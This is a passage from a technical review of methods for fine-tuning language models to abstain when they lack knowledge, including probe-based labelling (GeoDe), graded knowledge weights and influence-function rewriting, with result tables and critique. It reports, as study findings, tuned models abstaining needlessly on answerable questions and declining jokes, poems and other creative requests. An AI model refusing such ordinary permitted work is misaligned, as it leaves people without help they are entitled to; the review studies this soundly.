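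The complete method changes both the claims and the number of abstention examples. The resulting model abstained on 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning. The ordinarily tuned model had answered 248 of those 252 requests, and in 224 of its answers fewer than 40% of the claims were true. The new abstentions were less accurate for the varied entities. The model declined 54 requests that the ordinarily tuned model had answered, and in 8 of those answers at least 70% of the claims were true. In one of the 8, about the drug Lovenox, all 21 claims were true.

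False abstentions were more common on UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The following rates and d′ values follow from the published precision and recall:

| Unanswerable questions contain | Unanswerable declined, ordinary and rewritten data | Answerable declined, ordinary and rewritten data | d′, ordinary and rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false premise | 57%, 64% | 12%, 23% | 1.4, 1.1 |
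| An invented concept | 44%, 66% | 12%, 27% | 1.0, 1.0 |
| A noun replaced by an invented one | 51%, 79% | 24%, 47% | 0.7, 0.9 |

Recall Rewrite had the highest F1 score in all three tests, but d′ improved in only one. On these questions, the model mainly became more likely to abstain.

Some of the false abstentions follow a cue unrelated to knowledge. On a test of instruction-following, the model declined 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. None of its responses to 1,319 maths problems contained an abstention. The likely source is the training data, where the rewriting step had produced abstentions for prompts such as "Tell me a funny joke!". In seven cases, the rewriting step substituted an abstention even though it had removed no claims. The model seems to have learned from such examples to decline creative requests in general.

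Becker and colleagues judged what the base model knows by its answers and did not examine activations. Their results are therefore compatible with abstention being linked to a signal of missing knowledge, to the unfamiliarity of names, or to both.

### Choosing questions by their activations

An and colleagues use the model's activations, and not only whether its answers were right, to choose cleaner examples for abstention fine-tuning. Their method, GeoDe, works as follows:

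1. The model answers 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, and the researchers sort them by whether the answer was right.
2. They train a linear probe to predict the result from the final-layer activation x at the last token of the question.
3. They apply the probe to the remaining 77,000 or so training questions and compute each one's signed distance from the probe's boundary, d(x) = (w·x + b)/‖w‖.
4. They keep the quarter of the questions that lie farthest from the boundary on either side.
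5. If d(x) is positive, the question keeps its correct answer. If d(x) is negative, the target becomes "I don't know".
6. They fine-tune the model on these questions.

In step 5, the label depends only on the probe's output, regardless of what the model would have answered. The labels are therefore an exact function of one direction in the activations, which should make that direction easy for fine-tuning to reuse.

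An intermediate method uses the probe's labels without discarding any questions near the boundary. The scores below combine two F1 scores, one for answering questions the original model got right and one for abstaining on questions it got wrong. Only TriviaQA resembles the training data:

| Model and labels | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, right or wrong answers | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
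| Llama3-8B, probe | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama3-8B, probe, farthest quarter | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, right or wrong answers | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, probe | 73.3 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, probe, farthest quarter | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

GeoDe had the best score in every column. Its advantage over ordinary labels was about 5 points for Llama on each of the three new datasets, but for Qwen it was 2.9 points on Natural Questions and less than 1 point on the other two.

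Part of this improvement doesn't require activations. As a control, An and colleagues had Qwen answer each question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. This control scored 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on Natural Questions, and achieved nearly half of GeoDe's gain over ordinary labels. A second version of GeoDe, which uses the activation after the model's answer, did no better than the control on either dataset (75.6 and 60.0).

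The researchers attribute the gains to removing wrong labels, but the results for Qwen cast doubt on this explanation. The probe is hardly better than guessing near the boundary, with an AUROC below 0.6 for the nearest tenth of the questions. If wrong labels were the main problem, training on the nearest quarter should therefore be much worse than training on a random selection. Qwen scored 73.2 on TriviaQA after training on the nearest quarter, and 73.3 after training on a random selection with the probe's labels.

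Another explanation, from the reuse account, is that the model can learn to read the probe's direction from the probe's labels even when they are wrong about what the model knows, because they still match that direction. Questions far from the boundary have larger values of k·x and should strengthen the link more with each step. The score may also be insensitive to the choice of examples. Training on the quarter of questions nearest the boundary with shuffled labels would show whether the model learns anything from the labels there.

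GeoDe transferred unevenly to questions with documents. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, GeoDe scored 61.8, compared with 63.7 for ordinary labels, and the model answered 51.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 61.0%. When the researchers added a distracting passage, GeoDe scored higher, at 64.5 compared with 62.1. The version of GeoDe that uses the activation after the answer did better than ordinary labels in both cases.

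GeoDe measures an internal signal before fine-tuning but only behaviour afterwards. To find out whether the tuned model uses the probe's direction, researchers could remove that direction, or look at questions where the probe and the original model's result disagree. On trivia, a classifier that sees only the question can predict a model's errors better than a simple direction in the model's activations, so some of GeoDe's clearest examples may be questions whose wording makes them look easy or hard. Researchers would therefore also need a version of GeoDe in which a text classifier chooses and labels the questions.

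### Graded knowledge

The all-right-or-all-wrong control discards every question that a model can answer only some of the time. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) keeps these questions but gives them less weight. The researchers had the base model Llama 3.2 3B answer each training question five times, with different examples in the prompt. The share of correct answers is the question's knowledge score, s, and its weight in training is

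w = (5s + 1)/6

A question the model always answers correctly gets a weight of 1, and one it never answers correctly gets 1/6. If the score is zero, the target is the correct answer followed by a special token that means "I don't know". The model therefore answers first and then marks the answer as doubtful.

The main results compare this method with R-Tuning. On HaluEval, a general question set, the share of correct answers that the model needlessly marked as doubtful fell from 50% to 11%. The share of doubt marks that were justified rose from 80% to 92%. But both numbers can improve simply because a model uses the mark less often. The share of wrong answers that it marked, which follows from the published figures, shows what it gave up:

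| Test set | Wrong answers marked, R-Tuning and weighted | Correct answers marked, R-Tuning and weighted | d′, R-Tuning and weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 90%, 56% | 50%, 11% | 1.2, 1.4 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 90%, 51% | 75%, 22% | 0.6, 0.8 |
| SciQ (science) | 74%, 22% | 44%, 4% | 0.8, 1.0 |

Discrimination improved slightly on each test set, and the rest of the change came from a higher threshold. On SciQ, the weighted model left more than three quarters of its wrong answers unmarked. Most of the reduction in needless marks came from the labels rather than the weights, since five-answer labels with equal weights had already lowered the rate on HaluEval to 22%. The rate fell similarly on two datasets unlike the training data, from over 70% to below 20%.

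The model used the mark less often on test questions with higher knowledge scores, so the doubt it expressed was related to what the base model could do. The researchers also report that the tuned model's next-word probabilities stayed closer to the base model's than after ordinary fine-tuning. Both findings concern outputs, so they don't establish that an internal signal lies behind the mark. Even if one does, it might appear only once there is an answer to check, which would not help a model that has to abstain in its first words.

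### Tracing abstention to single examples

Instead of designing new training data, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, asked which examples in existing data affect abstention. They used influence functions, which estimate how a slight increase in one example's weight would change a chosen quantity f. Here f was the average log-probability of abstaining responses to 300 questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. The influence of an example z is

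I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the training loss on z. H⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, and it corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

One study ranked the training examples of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and selected the 2.5% at each end of the ranking. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight before retraining changed abstention little, and often in the wrong direction. Keeping the prompts but replacing the responses with abstentions raised it consistently. In OLMo2-7B, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained rose from 47% to 60% when the rewritten examples came from the top of the ranking, to 63% when they came from the bottom, and to only 50% when they were chosen at random. Replacing the responses with direct answers lowered abstention.

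The gain again came with more needless abstention. For the examples from the bottom of the ranking, the share of OLMo2-7B's abstentions that were justified fell from 77% to 68%, and overall accuracy stayed at 70%. Abstention increased much more on the two kinds of question that defined f than on subjective or underspecified questions. If all four kinds depended on one link, they should have improved together.

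To measure an internal signal, Luo and colleagues also trained a probe on separate data to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, and computed how far each training prompt lies along the probe's direction. The influential examples scored well above the average for the training data. In one prompt from the bottom of the ranking, the user asks whether two obscure pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the original response compares them anyway. According to the formula for η, training on an answer to a prompt with a strong signal should weaken the link between signal and abstention, and rewriting the answer as an abstention should strengthen it.

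Rewriting the responses to the highest-scoring prompts as abstentions had little effect, probably because many of them were abstentions already. Rewriting them as direct answers reduced abstention about as much as rewriting the influential examples did. Both results fit the formula, since an example can strengthen the link only if its signal is strong and its target changes.

However, these measurements describe the prompts, not what the models learned from them. Prompts about unanswerable questions share wording, so rewriting them could just as well teach models to respond to that wording. The signal also concerns questions that nobody can answer, rather than facts that a particular model lacks. A closer test of reuse would rewrite two groups of answered prompts with similar wording, one with a strong signal of missing knowledge and one with a weak signal. It would then tune a model on each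 group and check whether removing the signal reduces abstention more in the model tuned on the strong-signal group.
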